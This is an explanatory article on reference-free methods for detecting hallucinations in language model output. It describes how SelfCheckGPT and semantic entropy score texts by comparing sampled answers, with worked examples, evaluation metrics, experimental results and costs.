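# Checking generated text without a reference: self-checking by language models, and how far its scores can be trusted

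## What is reference-free self-checking?

Reference-free self-checking is a set of methods for estimating whether a language model's output is correct without a known correct answer to compare it with. A language model is a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and a self-check uses further output from the same model as evidence. One method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Another is to show the model an answer and ask whether it is right. Both produce a score, which can help a person or a program decide which statements to look up and which answers to hold back.

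A biography of a little-known person is a typical example of text that is hard to check against a reference. Suppose someone asks a model for the life of a regional painter who died decades ago. The model returns four fluent paragraphs that include a birthplace, a teacher, two exhibitions and a prize. The reader has no encyclopedia entry to compare them with, and can't judge their accuracy by their fluency, because an invented prize reads as smoothly as a real one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a similar test set from biographies of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had no extensive biographies online.

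A smaller example shows how repeating a question can reveal errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A reader who doesn't know the birthday would have no particular reason to doubt any one of these answers alone, but can tell from all three that at least two are false.

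### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model generates text in tokens, which are pieces of text often three or four characters long. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. A complete answer drawn this way is called a sample.

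Samples differ more when the model spreads probability over many possible next words. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a". Messi appears often in the training text, so "footballer" is likely to get a high probability and "carpenter" a tiny one, and nearly every sample continues the same way. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities may be almost equal across many professions, so sampling picks one more or less at random. That choice also affects the text that follows. Once a sample contains "carpenter", a workshop and an apprenticeship become likely continuations, and a second sample that started with "lawyer" will continue very differently.

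A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, these stay the same at temperature 1. They become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Even then, two runs on a commercial service may differ. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, describes a "seed" setting for repeating a random draw but does not guarantee identical results.

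### Scoring with a reference, and without one

The traditional way to score generated text is to compare it with a reference, a text that people have written or checked and accept as correct. The simplest scores count shared words, so they can rank a wrong output above a right one. If the reference is "She moved to Leeds in 1931", the wrong output "She moved to Leeds in 1913" contains five of its six words, while the correct output "Leeds became her home in 1931" contains only three. Better measures of similarity reduce this problem, and so does having several references for each item, since the same fact can be worded in many ways. But somebody has to write and check every reference. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) gives this work as a main reason for evaluating without references, and adds that for some tasks, such as replying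 in a conversation, even writing a reference is difficult. In the painter example, a reader who had a reliable biography to use as a reference would hardly need the model's.

Reference-free evaluation scores a text using only the input and the text itself. Some of the methods that Ito and colleagues survey still depend on people indirectly, because they train a scoring program on large collections of human ratings. Three approaches can work without such ratings and need little more than language models.

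One way for a model to check its own text without a reference is to compare repeated samples. Claims that recur across samples count as better supported than claims that appear in only some of them. SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence of a passage against other passages sampled from the same prompt. Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings.

Another method is to ask a model for a verdict. The prompt in *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is typical. It contains the question and a possible answer, and offers the choices "A. True" and "B. False". The score is the probability that the model gives to "A". Other prompts ask for a grade, with or without reasons. A language model in this role is called a judge. Unlike a comparison of samples, a judge can apply almost any criterion that fits in a prompt, including politeness and accuracy.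 The verdict is a self-check if the judge is the model that wrote the text. Evaluation by a different model is still reference-free, but the evidence comes from outside the model that wrote the text.

The remaining approach is to score the text with another model's probabilities. The second model only reads the finished text and computes how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. An improbable name or date then looks suspect. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so long texts score lower merely for being long. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each come to only 0.12. Researchers therefore usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities. A more serious problem is that the score reflects how surprising the wording is as well as how surprising the claim is, so a true statement in an odd phrasing can look doubtful.

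### What the evaluator has access to

Which of these methods people can use depends on how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, they see only the text it generates. Grey-box access adds the token probabilities, and white-box access adds the internal states, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers with white-box access can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from those numbers whether an answer is right, but this requires answers already marked right or wrong.

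Much of the appeal of comparing samples is that it needs only the model's text output (black-box access). Asking for a verdict in words also needs only the text, but using the probability of "A" in the true-or-false prompt requires access to the model's token probabilities (grey-box access). Manakul and colleagues describe scoring the text with the probabilities of a second, open model when those of the model that wrote it are unavailable.

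That restriction remains. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, a guide to a 2026 model, states that requests that set the temperature or ask for token probabilities return an error unless the model's reasoning is switched off. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting. Users of such models can still draw as many samples as they will pay for, but they have less control over how much those samples vary and cannot always reproduce the settings under which researchers tested a method.

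### What can be wrong with a text

A text can be judged on its truth, its faithfulness to a source and its general quality. Truth concerns the world. An answer that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia is false, because the capital is Riyadh. Faithfulness concerns whether the source supports what the text says. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a passage that says plastic pollution harms marine life, and an answer, supposedly based on it, that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. The answer may well be true, but the passage does not say it. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. General quality covers the rest, such as whether the text is coherent, needlessly long or rude.

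Self-checking by sampling is mainly meant to detect false statements. It can miss poor style, because ten samples can all be tedious in the same way. When a source document exists, comparing the text with it is usually a more direct test of faithfulness than comparing the text with other samples.

Untrue or unsupported output is commonly called hallucination, which Alansari and Luqman define as content that is fluent but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is a plausible title for his field but not the correct one.

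Self-checking depends on whether a wrong answer changes when someone repeats the question. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

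A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. Widespread falsehoods are one plausible source. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) points to the false claim that vaccines cause autism, which appears so often in writing that a model may absorb it as a pattern. Such a model could give the same false answer every time. Tan and colleagues take the model's greedy answer, draw 15 more samples, and call a wrong answer self-consistent only if all 16 mean the same thing. This cutoff is a convention. An error that appears in 15 of the 16 answers counts as inconsistent, and presumably many real errors are close to the cutoff.

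### Deciding whether two answers agree

Judging whether all 16 mean the same thing requires a test of sameness, and comparing words is not enough, as the Leeds example showed. The usual test is entailment. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "She moved to Leeds in 1931" entails "She moved to Leeds", but not the reverse, because the shorter statement doesn't give the year. If two statements entail each other, they mean the same thing for practical purposes. Entailment also depends on context. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris".

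Natural language inference (NLI) classifiers automate the test. They take two texts and predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). These classifiers are also language models, and they make mistakes too.

### Measuring how good a detector is

A self-check that gives each answer a suspicion score is an error detector, and researchers test it on questions whose correct answers they know. For example, it might give two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

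Acting on the scores requires a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector flags three answers, two of which are wrong. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is two thirds. Its recall, the share of wrong answers that it flags, is 100%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves one flagged answer, which is wrong, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. The five answers make six such pairs. The detector ranks five of them correctly and gets one backwards (0.4 against 0.5), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

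A detector with a good AUROC can still be poor for a given use, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. Suppose there are thirty right answers instead of three, ten at each of the same scores. AUROC stays at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.3 now flags two wrong answers and ten right ones, so precision drops to 17%.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures. A system that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but is badly calibrated if it makes many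 errors. The distinction matters for sampling because agreement between samples is easily mistaken for a probability. If nine of ten samples name the same teacher for the painter, we would still have to test whether that level of agreement corresponds to a 90% chance of being right.

### Choosing an answer by vote

Agreement between samples can also be used to pick an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed this for problems where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Their method samples many lines of reasoning for the same problem, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. They hypothesized that a hard problem has several valid lines of reasoning that lead to its one correct answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to lead to the same answer.

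*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the vote can succeed even if most samples are wrong, provided that the wrong answers differ from one another. For example, if three samples in ten give the correct answer, 18, and the other seven give seven different numbers, 18 wins. If four of those seven agreed on 26 instead, 26 would win, and drawing more samples in the same proportions would only reinforce the error.

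Voting and self-checking both compare several sampled answers, but self-checking keeps track of how strongly the samples agree, while voting returns only the winner. The winner is the same whether all ten samples agree or only three do and the rest all differ. Voting also requires answers that a program can tally, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues noted that the idea could in principle extend to open-ended text, given a good measure of whether two generated texts agree or contradict each other. Comparing sampled biographies of the painter requires such a measure, because no two will match word for word.

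## How does SelfCheckGPT score a text by sampling?

Long texts never match word for word, so SelfCheckGPT checks one sentence at a time. Manakul and colleagues released it in March 2023 and presented it that December at EMNLP, a research conference on language processing. Researchers still use it as a standard baseline; for example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a version of it.

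The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the prompt. This main response is the text to check.
2. The same model answers the same prompt N more times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
3. A program splits the main response into sentences.
4. An evaluator compares each sentence with each of the N samples. Every comparison gives a number, and the average of the N numbers is the sentence's score. A score near 0 means that the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 means that they don't.
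5. The average of the sentence scores is the score for the whole passage.

SelfCheckGPT scores only the sentences in the main response, so it can flag false additions but not omissions. If eighteen of twenty samples mention that the painter spent a decade in Paris and the main response leaves this out, the score doesn't change.

The average in the last step can also hide an isolated error. If nine sentences score 0.05 and a tenth, about an invented prize, scores 0.90, the passage scores 0.135. The version in *OpenHalDet* therefore uses the highest sentence score, here 0.90. That makes sense if one false sentence is enough to make the text unacceptable, but it's a worse guide to overall accuracy. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared both options across several scoring methods in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, and found that using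 the worst part of a text instead of the average lowered the correlation with its factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

### Five ways to compare a sentence with a sample

Step 4 leaves open how the comparison works, and Manakul and colleagues tested five options.

The first uses BERTScore, an existing measure of similarity between texts. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, then matches each word in one text to the closest word in the other. For each sentence of the main response, SelfCheckGPT finds the most similar sentence in every sample, averages these similarities over the samples, and subtracts the average from 1. This method can miss contradictions. In the painter's biography, "She was born in Hull in 1908" and "She was born in York in 1911" look similar because they share the same structure and most of the same words, even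 though they can't both be true.

The question-answering variant turns a sentence into multiple-choice questions. From the sentence about Hull, one program might write "Where was she born?" with the options Hull, York, Leeds and Dublin. A second program answers the question from the main response and then from each sample. The score is based on how often the samples' answers differ from the main response's, leaving out questions that the text can't answer. This makes the comparison depend more on facts than on wording, but it adds two more programs that can make mistakes.

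The n-gram variant uses runs of n consecutive words, and the version that worked best used single words (unigrams). It pools the samples with the main response, computes each word's frequency in the pool, and scores a sentence by the negative natural logarithm of its rarest word's frequency. Suppose the pool holds 3,885 words, about 185 for each of 21 texts. If a sentence's rarest word is the surname of the painter's teacher, and it appears once in every text, its frequency is 1 in 185 and the sentence scores about 5.2. If the surname appears only once, in the main response, its frequency is 1 in 3,885 and the score rises to about 8.3. Unlike the other four scores, this one can exceed 1.

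The NLI variant gives an NLI classifier the sample as the first text and the sentence as the second. Manakul and colleagues ignored the "neutral" outcome and rescaled the other two. If e is the classifier's probability of entailment and c its probability of contradiction, then for each sample

P(contradiction) = c / (e + c)

and the score for the sentence is the average over all N samples:

NLI score = (1/N) × [P₁(contradiction) + P₂(contradiction) + … + Pₙ(contradiction)], where the last term is for sample N.

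For example, suppose the sentence is "She was born in Hull in 1908" and there are five samples. The third sample agrees on Hull, and the other four give other birthplaces. The classifier might return contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.7. The sentence's score is their average, 0.69.

The prompting variant hands the comparison to a language model. The prompt contains one sample as "context", followed by the sentence, and asks whether the context supports the sentence. The model has to answer Yes or No. A Yes counts as 0, a No as 1, and any other reply (N/A) as 0.5. Writing x for these values, the score is again an average:

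Prompting score = (1/N) × [x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ], where the last term is for sample N.

Suppose the next sentence names the painter's teacher, and the five replies are Yes, No, No, N/A and No. The values are 0, 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.7. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, answered Yes or No about 98% of the time, so few replies were unusable.

The NLI and prompting scores look similar, but they differ when a sample doesn't mention the claim being checked. Suppose the main response credits the painter with a prize and a sample doesn't mention prizes. With the prompting score, the right reply is No, because the sample doesn't support the claim, so the comparison counts as 1. An NLI classifier should return mostly "neutral", say 0.90, with 0.08 for contradiction and 0.02 for entailment. Dropping the neutral part and rescaling gives 0.08 / 0.10, or 0.8. If the two small numbers were swapped,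 the result would be 0.2. The NLI score therefore depends on two small probabilities that may mean very little. The version in *OpenHalDet* doesn't rescale, so it would count this comparison as 0.08, and a sample that doesn't mention the claim would hardly count against the sentence.

This matters because the other samples often omit an invented detail rather than contradict it. When Bouchard and colleagues scored single claims instead of sentences, the plain probability of entailment, which counts a sample that doesn't mention a claim as not supporting it, did better than the rescaled ratio for all ten combinations of model and dataset.

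### The experiment with GPT-3 biographies

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues needed generated text in which people had marked the errors. They picked 238 people at random from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. This left out most of the very obscure subjects, so the typical person in the test was probably better documented than the regional painter. They then asked GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) to write a Wikipedia passage about each person. They generated the main responses at temperature 0 and drew 20 more samples for each one at temperature 1.

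The passages contained 1,908 sentences, about eight per passage. Annotators checked each sentence against sources such as Wikipedia and web searches. They labeled 516 sentences (27%) as accurate, 631 (33%) as partly false but still about the right subject, and 761 (40%) as entirely made up. The main results combine the last two groups, which makes 73% of the sentences non-factual.

Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree, was 0.595 with three labels and 0.748 with two. The annotators mostly agreed on whether a sentence contained an error, and less often on how bad it was. Where they disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the harsher label.

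The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, given here as a percentage. Each threshold gives one pair of precision and recall values, and the area under the curve through these pairs summarizes all thresholds in one number. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how common the errors are. A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of false sentences, so it would score 72.96 on these passages.

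| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (least likely token) | 87.51 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| SelfCheckGPT, unigram | 85.63 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
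| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.42 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

Much of the prompting variant's score of 93.42 comes from the high share of errors, which puts random guessing only 27 points below a perfect score. Prompting closes about 76% of that gap, NLI about 72%, and the best baseline about 54%. That baseline scores each sentence by its least likely token, so it needs access to GPT-3's token probabilities, while prompting and NLI, the two best variants of SelfCheckGPT, use only text.

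The other three variants (BERTScore, question answering and unigrams) all scored below the token-probability baseline on false sentences, so repeated sampling alone wasn't enough to beat it. The comparison also has to detect when two similar sentences make incompatible claims, or when a sample doesn't support a claim. Scores based on a second model's probabilities did even worse, reaching at most 80.92 with LLaMA-30B.

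A user may care more about which sentences are safe to keep. Only 27% of the sentences were true, and the prompting variant scored 67.09 at finding them, well above guessing but far from reliable. Manakul and colleagues also tried a harder version of the first task. They removed 32 passages that were entirely fabricated, as can happen when the model has no information and writes about an imaginary person. The detectors then had to find only the entirely made-up sentences in the remaining passages. Guessing would score 29.72 on this task, and the prompting variant scored 53.19. Recognizing that a whole biography is fiction is much easier than finding the invented sentences in a partly accurate one.

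For whole passages, SelfCheckGPT was tested on how closely its average score tracked the average of the human labels (0 for accurate, 0.5 for partly false and 1 for made up). The prompting variant had a Pearson correlation of 78.32, where 100 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A straight-line fit would therefore account for about 61% of the variation in the human ratings (0.7832 squared). This is good enough to sort many biographies so that an editor can start with the worst, but it leaves plenty of room for error about any single one.

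### Changing the samples, the comparing model and the evidence

Manakul and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. Such experiments, known as ablations, help to show which parts matter.

More samples gave better results, but each additional sample helped less. With 4 samples instead of 20, the prompting variant's passage correlation fell only from 78.32 to 76.47. The n-gram variant needed the most samples before its results levelled off, which makes sense because it estimates word frequencies from them. Bouchard and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, with negligible gains beyond five samples.

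The second ablation changed the model that makes the comparisons. In the headline results for prompting, GPT-3 wrote the passages and samples, but ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) gave the Yes or No verdicts, so 93.42 and 78.32 come from a partly external check. GPT-3 was only modestly less accurate at checking its own text. With 4 samples, the correlation was 73.11 when GPT-3 gave the verdicts and 76.47 when ChatGPT did. Manakul and colleagues report that a smaller GPT-3 model and LLaMA failed to follow the comparison prompt effectively.

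The most informative ablation replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article and kept the sentences, labels and comparing model the same. Passage-level correlation rose from 78.32 to 85.90 for the prompting variant and from 74.14 to 78.84 for the NLI variant.

One real paragraph was therefore better evidence than twenty generated passages. It also took less computation, since each sentence needed one comparison instead of twenty. But the samples provided most of the same benefit, so someone with no source could still rank the passages fairly well. Manakul and colleagues point out that no database covers everything people ask a model to write about.

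Replacing the samples with Wikipedia improved the prompting variant mainly at finding true sentences, where its score rose from 67.09 to 73.24. Its score for finding false sentences barely changed (93.42 with samples and 93.59 with Wikipedia). The score for finding true sentences depends mostly on the sentences that look best supported, and samples are likely to do worse on these for two reasons. If the model repeats a false claim in every sample, the claim gets a score near 0 and is grouped with the true sentences. If the model produces a true detail in only a few samples, the detail gets a high score and drops out of that group. Wikipedia can correct both errors, but the published figures don't show which was more common.

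Samples can only partly replace evidence because they come from the same model as the claim. They show whether the model tends to repeat a claim, while an encyclopedia gives information about the person. On these biographies, samples and encyclopedia usually agreed because many of the details GPT-3 invented changed from one sample to the next. The method does not guarantee such agreement for another model or subject.

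The improvement of about 7.6 points is only a rough measure of what samples lack. The annotators could consult Wikipedia when they labelled the sentences, which gives an evaluator that uses Wikipedia an advantage. But an opening paragraph leaves out most of a person's life, so it would not support many true sentences, and a full article might have made the improvement larger. BERTScore and question answering, however, did no better with the Wikipedia paragraph than with samples, and the n-gram variant did clearly worse, since one paragraph contains too few words for useful counts.

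### How the results hold up with newer models

All of these figures come from one kind of text, written by one model in 2023. OpenAI announced that the model, text-davinci-003, would no longer be available from 4 January 2024. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) reused the 238 passages and their labels to test the prompting variant with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.92 and 0.90, close to the original 0.9342. A model that fits on a single graphics card can apparently now do this checking, which LLaMA failed at in 2023. But GPT-3 wrote the text being checked, so these results don't show how well the method catches newer models' errors.

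Bouchard and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They had five more recent models write biographies of 500 people, with 10 samples for each. One of the scores they tested is exactly 1 minus SelfCheckGPT's NLI score. When they averaged this score over the sentences of a biography, its correlation with factual accuracy was 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.39 for GPT-4o mini, 0.34 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.33 for GPT-4o. The corresponding figure for GPT-3 was 0.74.

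This is a large drop, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say what caused it. Bouchard and colleagues used a different NLI classifier and half as many samples, and had a language model grade sentences against Wikipedia. The GPT-3 set also included those 32 passages of pure fiction, which are easy to rank and tend to raise a correlation. A more worrying possibility is that newer models repeat their mistakes more consistently, which would weaken any method based on sampling. The figures of 0.74 and 0.78 are therefore poor guesses for how well SelfCheckGPT would rank biographies by a current model. They are also a poor guide to other kinds of text, where results vary widely.

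### What it costs

The number of model calls depends on the number of samples and sentences. Checking an eight-sentence passage with 20 samples takes 20 calls to generate the samples and 20 × 8 = 160 calls to compare each sentence with each sample, so 180 calls to check the output of one. The evaluator reads a complete sample for each comparison. If a sample is about 185 tokens long, like the main passages, the evaluator reads almost 30,000 tokens to check a 185-token text. The user pays for every call, although the replies are only one word long and the calls can run in parallel, which shortens the wait. For all 1,908 sentences in the experiment, the prompting variant needed 38,160 comparisons.

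The NLI variant makes the same number of comparisons with a much smaller model, which people can run on their own hardware. In the 2023 experiment it was less than one point behind prompting at finding false sentences, so it's the obvious choice when money is tight. The question-answering variant is slow and less accurate. When Gupta and colleagues timed the methods on short factual questions with Llama 3.1, this variant took an average of 58.9 seconds per question, compared with 13.35 for prompting.

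*Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the computation needed for sampling. It reports that samples for the same prompt often begin with the same words. Three answers to "What is the capital of Brazil?" may all start with "The capital of Brazil is", and a standard system computes those words from scratch each time. The paper's software stores the calculations from earlier samples and reuses them for as long as a new sample matches a stored one. It also lowers the temperature for words that seem to carry little information, so that more of the text matches.

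Gao and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions with two open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Generating the samples became 1.9 to 2.8 times faster, and the AUROC averaged over seven detection methods fell by at most about half a point. They report that no single method lost more than 2.9%, but in their results table SelfCheckGPT fell from 65.1 to 60.1 on one dataset with Mistral. In other cases it improved by two or three points, so some of these changes may be noise.

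The savings would probably be smaller for biographies. Once a new sample differs by one word from every stored sample, the software can't reuse anything after that word, and passages about a little-known person are likely to diverge within the first sentence. The technique also doesn't reduce the 160 comparisons, and it requires running the model oneself, so people with only black-box access can't use it. They can draw fewer samples instead. Drawing five rather than twenty cuts the 180 calls to 45, and the ablations suggest that little accuracy is lost.

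## How can agreement be measured by meaning instead of wording?

Semantic entropy scores a question by how widely a model's answers to it vary in meaning, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of a finished text. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in June 2024.

### Why counting wordings overstates uncertainty

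Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. It is calculated by multiplying each probability by its natural logarithm, adding up the results and reversing the sign, which gives a value in units called nats.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris 90% of the probability. Counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer lowers the entropy to 0.33.

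The problem gets worse as answers get longer, because there are more ways to phrase a sentence than a single word. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction includes refineries, power plants and mills. Its answers all named the industrial sector, but their openings and word order differed. Entropy over wordings flagged the question as a likely confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

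### From ten answers to one number

The calculation has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1.
2. An evaluator sorts the answers into clusters, so that answers in the same cluster mean the same thing.
3. A program computes the entropy over the clusters.

In the second step, the first answer starts a cluster. The program then compares each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster until it finds a match, meaning that each answer entails the other. An answer without a match starts a new cluster. Ten answers take nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. The evaluator makes two judgements per comparison, one in each direction, so the total is between 18 and 90. The program also gives the evaluator the question, because entailment depends on context.

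Any NLI classifier can compare the answers. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, which is much smaller than the models it checked. For the single-sentence answers in the *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", because its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

If the answers form k clusters, C₁ to Cₖ, the semantic entropy (SE) is

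SE = −[P(C₁) ln P(C₁) + P(C₂) ln P(C₂) + … + P(Cₖ) ln P(Cₖ)]

where P(C) is the estimated probability that an answer falls in cluster C. With grey-box access, the program gets this from the token probabilities. It computes a probability for each sampled answer, adds these up within each cluster, and divides by the total for all clusters. The answer probabilities use the average log-probability per token, to correct for length.

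Discrete semantic entropy can be computed from the sampled text alone. It estimates P(C), the probability of a meaning cluster C, as the share of samples in that cluster. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

Take the question of where the regional painter was born. If seven of ten answers give Hull, two give York and one gives Leeds, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms come to 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.80 nats. Other splits of ten answers give these values:

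| Cluster sizes | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 |

Ten answers with the same meaning score 0 whether they are right or wrong. If all ten give Hull as the painter's birthplace, the score is 0 even if the painter was born in York.

Semantic entropy is not a probability of error either. The 7–2–1 split scores higher than the 5–5 split because it contains more meanings. But if only one birthplace can be right, at least half the answers in the 5–5 split are wrong, while as few as three in ten may be wrong in the 7–2–1 split.

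Semantic entropy also scores the question as a whole rather than each answer, so Hull, York and Leeds all get 0.80. SelfCheckGPT would give a sentence naming Leeds a much worse score than one naming Hull. Because semantic entropy doesn't score individual answers, researchers testing it have to choose which answer to mark as right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues generated one more answer at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best answer, and marked that.

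### How well it worked in 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested the first version on OPT, a family of open models. On TriviaQA, the largest model (30 billion parameters) averaged 3.89 different meanings per ten samples when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and simply counting the meanings did almost as well, at 0.79. On CoQA, where the model could read a passage containing the answer, semantic entropy scored 0.77 and the count scored 0.66.

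The *Nature* study was broader. It used five question sets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary mathematics (SVAMP), with 400 test questions from each. Six models answered them: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the results were:

| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
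|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples, token probabilities and an entailment model | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | Sampled answers and up to 20 marked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | Samples and token probabilities | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | The model's internal states and marked training answers | 0.687 |

Plain entropy is the most useful comparison because it also uses sampled answers and their token probabilities but doesn't group the answers by meaning. The grouping therefore appears to account for most of the ten-point difference.

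The classifier is a logistic regression probe on the model's final internal state. It did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training on marked answers. It was also stable, averaging between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

Farquhar and colleagues made confabulation more likely than in many real uses by withholding the passages that accompany some of the questions, because with the passages the models made too few errors to study. GPT-4 marked the answers against references, and the researchers compared its marking with human judgement, though using a model as the marker raises other problems. The models tested are also old now. Asking the model worked better with larger models, and the researchers noted that it might catch up for very capable ones, so its nine-point deficit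 in 2024 may not hold for the models of 2026.

Farquhar and colleagues estimated in a blog post that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. They recommended about five samples for practical use.

### Applying it to longer texts

A biography of a painter makes many claims, so two samples can agree on some and disagree on others. Regenerating each sentence and clustering the results doesn't solve this, because one new sentence may describe her family and the next her career. These differences reflect the order in which the model presents facts and have little to do with whether it would repeat them.

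Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. For each question, a program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim.
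5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Suppose the biography names Ernest Holroyd as the painter's teacher. One of the questions might be "Who taught her to paint?" If all three new answers are "Holroyd", the entropy is 0. If one gives a different name, it is 0.56. If the three answers differ from Holroyd and from each other, it reaches 1.39, the maximum for four items. The four items include the original claim because, without it, three new answers that agreed on a different name would score 0 and make the claim look safe.

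This kind of text required two changes. GPT-4 often declined to answer, and a set of refusals could form one large cluster and look like agreement, so the program assigned the maximum entropy if more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided". Farquhar and colleagues also relaxed the matching rule because DeBERTa, which compared the answers in this experiment, missed more true matches than the GPT models did. Two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

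The researchers tested the procedure on GPT-4's biographies of the 21 little-known people. They checked each of the 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found 45 false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and a higher AUROC than showing it the regenerated answers and then asking ten times whether the original was true.

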